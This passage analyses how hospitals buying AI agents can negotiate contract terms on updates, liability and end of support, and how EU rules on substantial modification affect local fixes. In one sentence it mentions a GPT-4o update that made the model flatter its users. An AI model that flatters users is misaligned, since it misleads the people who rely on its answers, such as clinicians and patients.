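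The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) lists one-sided contract terms among the main risks of buying AI. The council is a US coalition of healthcare organizations and companies, and people from hospitals and device makers wrote the guide. It advises hospitals to seek contracts that state who is liable for AI errors and that apply liability limits and promises of compensation to both sides. It also advises them to ask for the right to audit security, a list of the outside models and services in the product, notice when performance declines, and help in investigating failures. The guide says contracts should not restrict reports of safety problems to regulators.

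Several of the requests concern updates, and some of them conflict with the way vendors maintain a shared model.

| What the guide advises buyers to seek | Why it may be hard to get |
|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours for security patches | A vendor may need to repair a dangerous fault sooner |
| A separate test system before an update goes live | The hospital needs staff and test cases to make use of it |
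| The right to delay or reject an update | The vendor has to keep old versions running for some customers |
| A way to return to the previous version | The old version may contain the fault that the update repaired |
| 12 to 18 months' notice before the product ends | OpenAI promises six months for most models and listed three for GPT-4o |

A right to reject updates would have protected a hospital from the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. But that right would also let a hospital keep a version with a known fault. The hospital could instead ask for a short delay to run its own tests, with an exception for urgent fixes.

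The guide is voluntary, and it offers no evidence on how often vendors accept these terms or whether the terms prevent injuries. It also doesn't cover AI applications that hospitals develop themselves. A hospital that runs an open-weight model may have no vendor to negotiate with, so it has to write the same rules for its own staff, including who tests an update and who can stop the agent.

### Whether shifting responsibility encourages care

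There is a strong argument for making whoever modifies an agent responsible for it. A hospital that retrains an agent knows what data it used and can test the result on its own patients, while the vendor may not know that anything changed. The European Commission reasons similarly about very large modifications, because it believes the original provider can't reasonably foresee the risks they create. If the vendor had to pay for every customer's mistakes, it would probably forbid customization or charge all its customers for the risk. Hospitals would also have less reason to test before making a change.

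Schnurr replies that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage deployers and vendors from improving their systems, for fear of new legal duties. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which have an interest in lighter rules, supported or contributed to the series that published this analysis, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. The concern is still reasonable. When Dutch nurses could not scan certain antibiotics, the hospital needed a local repair. If a similar repair to an AI agent required a full reassessment, staff might keep working around the fault.

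The two arguments partly concern different costs: liability for harm and the cost of reassessing a modified system. Liability rises with the danger of a change, whereas reassessment may cost almost the same for a good change as for a bad one. Suppose a repair would cost a hospital $20,000 and prevent $60,000 worth of harm to patients, while another change would save the hospital $20,000 but cause $60,000 worth of harm. If the hospital has to pay for the harm its agent causes, it has a reason to make the repair and reject the other change. If it instead has to pay $150,000 to reassess any modified system, it has a reason to reject both.

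Liability alone is not enough, because patients and their lawyers often can't tell that software caused an injury. A hospital has little reason to fear a claim over a warning that never appeared, such as the missing thyroid alerts for patients on amiodarone. Some testing before a change must therefore be compulsory, though it can be in proportion to the risk. The EU's general guidance on product rules already lets a manufacturer skip repeat tests on parts that a modification did not affect. With a language model, however, it is hard to know which behavior a change did not affect.

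Vendors could make useful repairs easier by planning for them. An FDA change control plan or a European conformity assessment can specify in advance which local changes are acceptable and which tests they must pass. A hospital that stays within those limits would not need a new approval, and the vendor would remain responsible for the design of the tests. But vendors have an incentive to allow few changes in advance, since the customer may become responsible for any change the plan or assessment doesn't cover.

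Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodically reassessing whether minor updates have together changed a system substantially. This would suit a hospital that edits its agent's instructions every week, since each edit might be too small to justify a full review. It would also add work, and the hospital would need to have kept a record of every edit, as management of change requires at a chemical plant.
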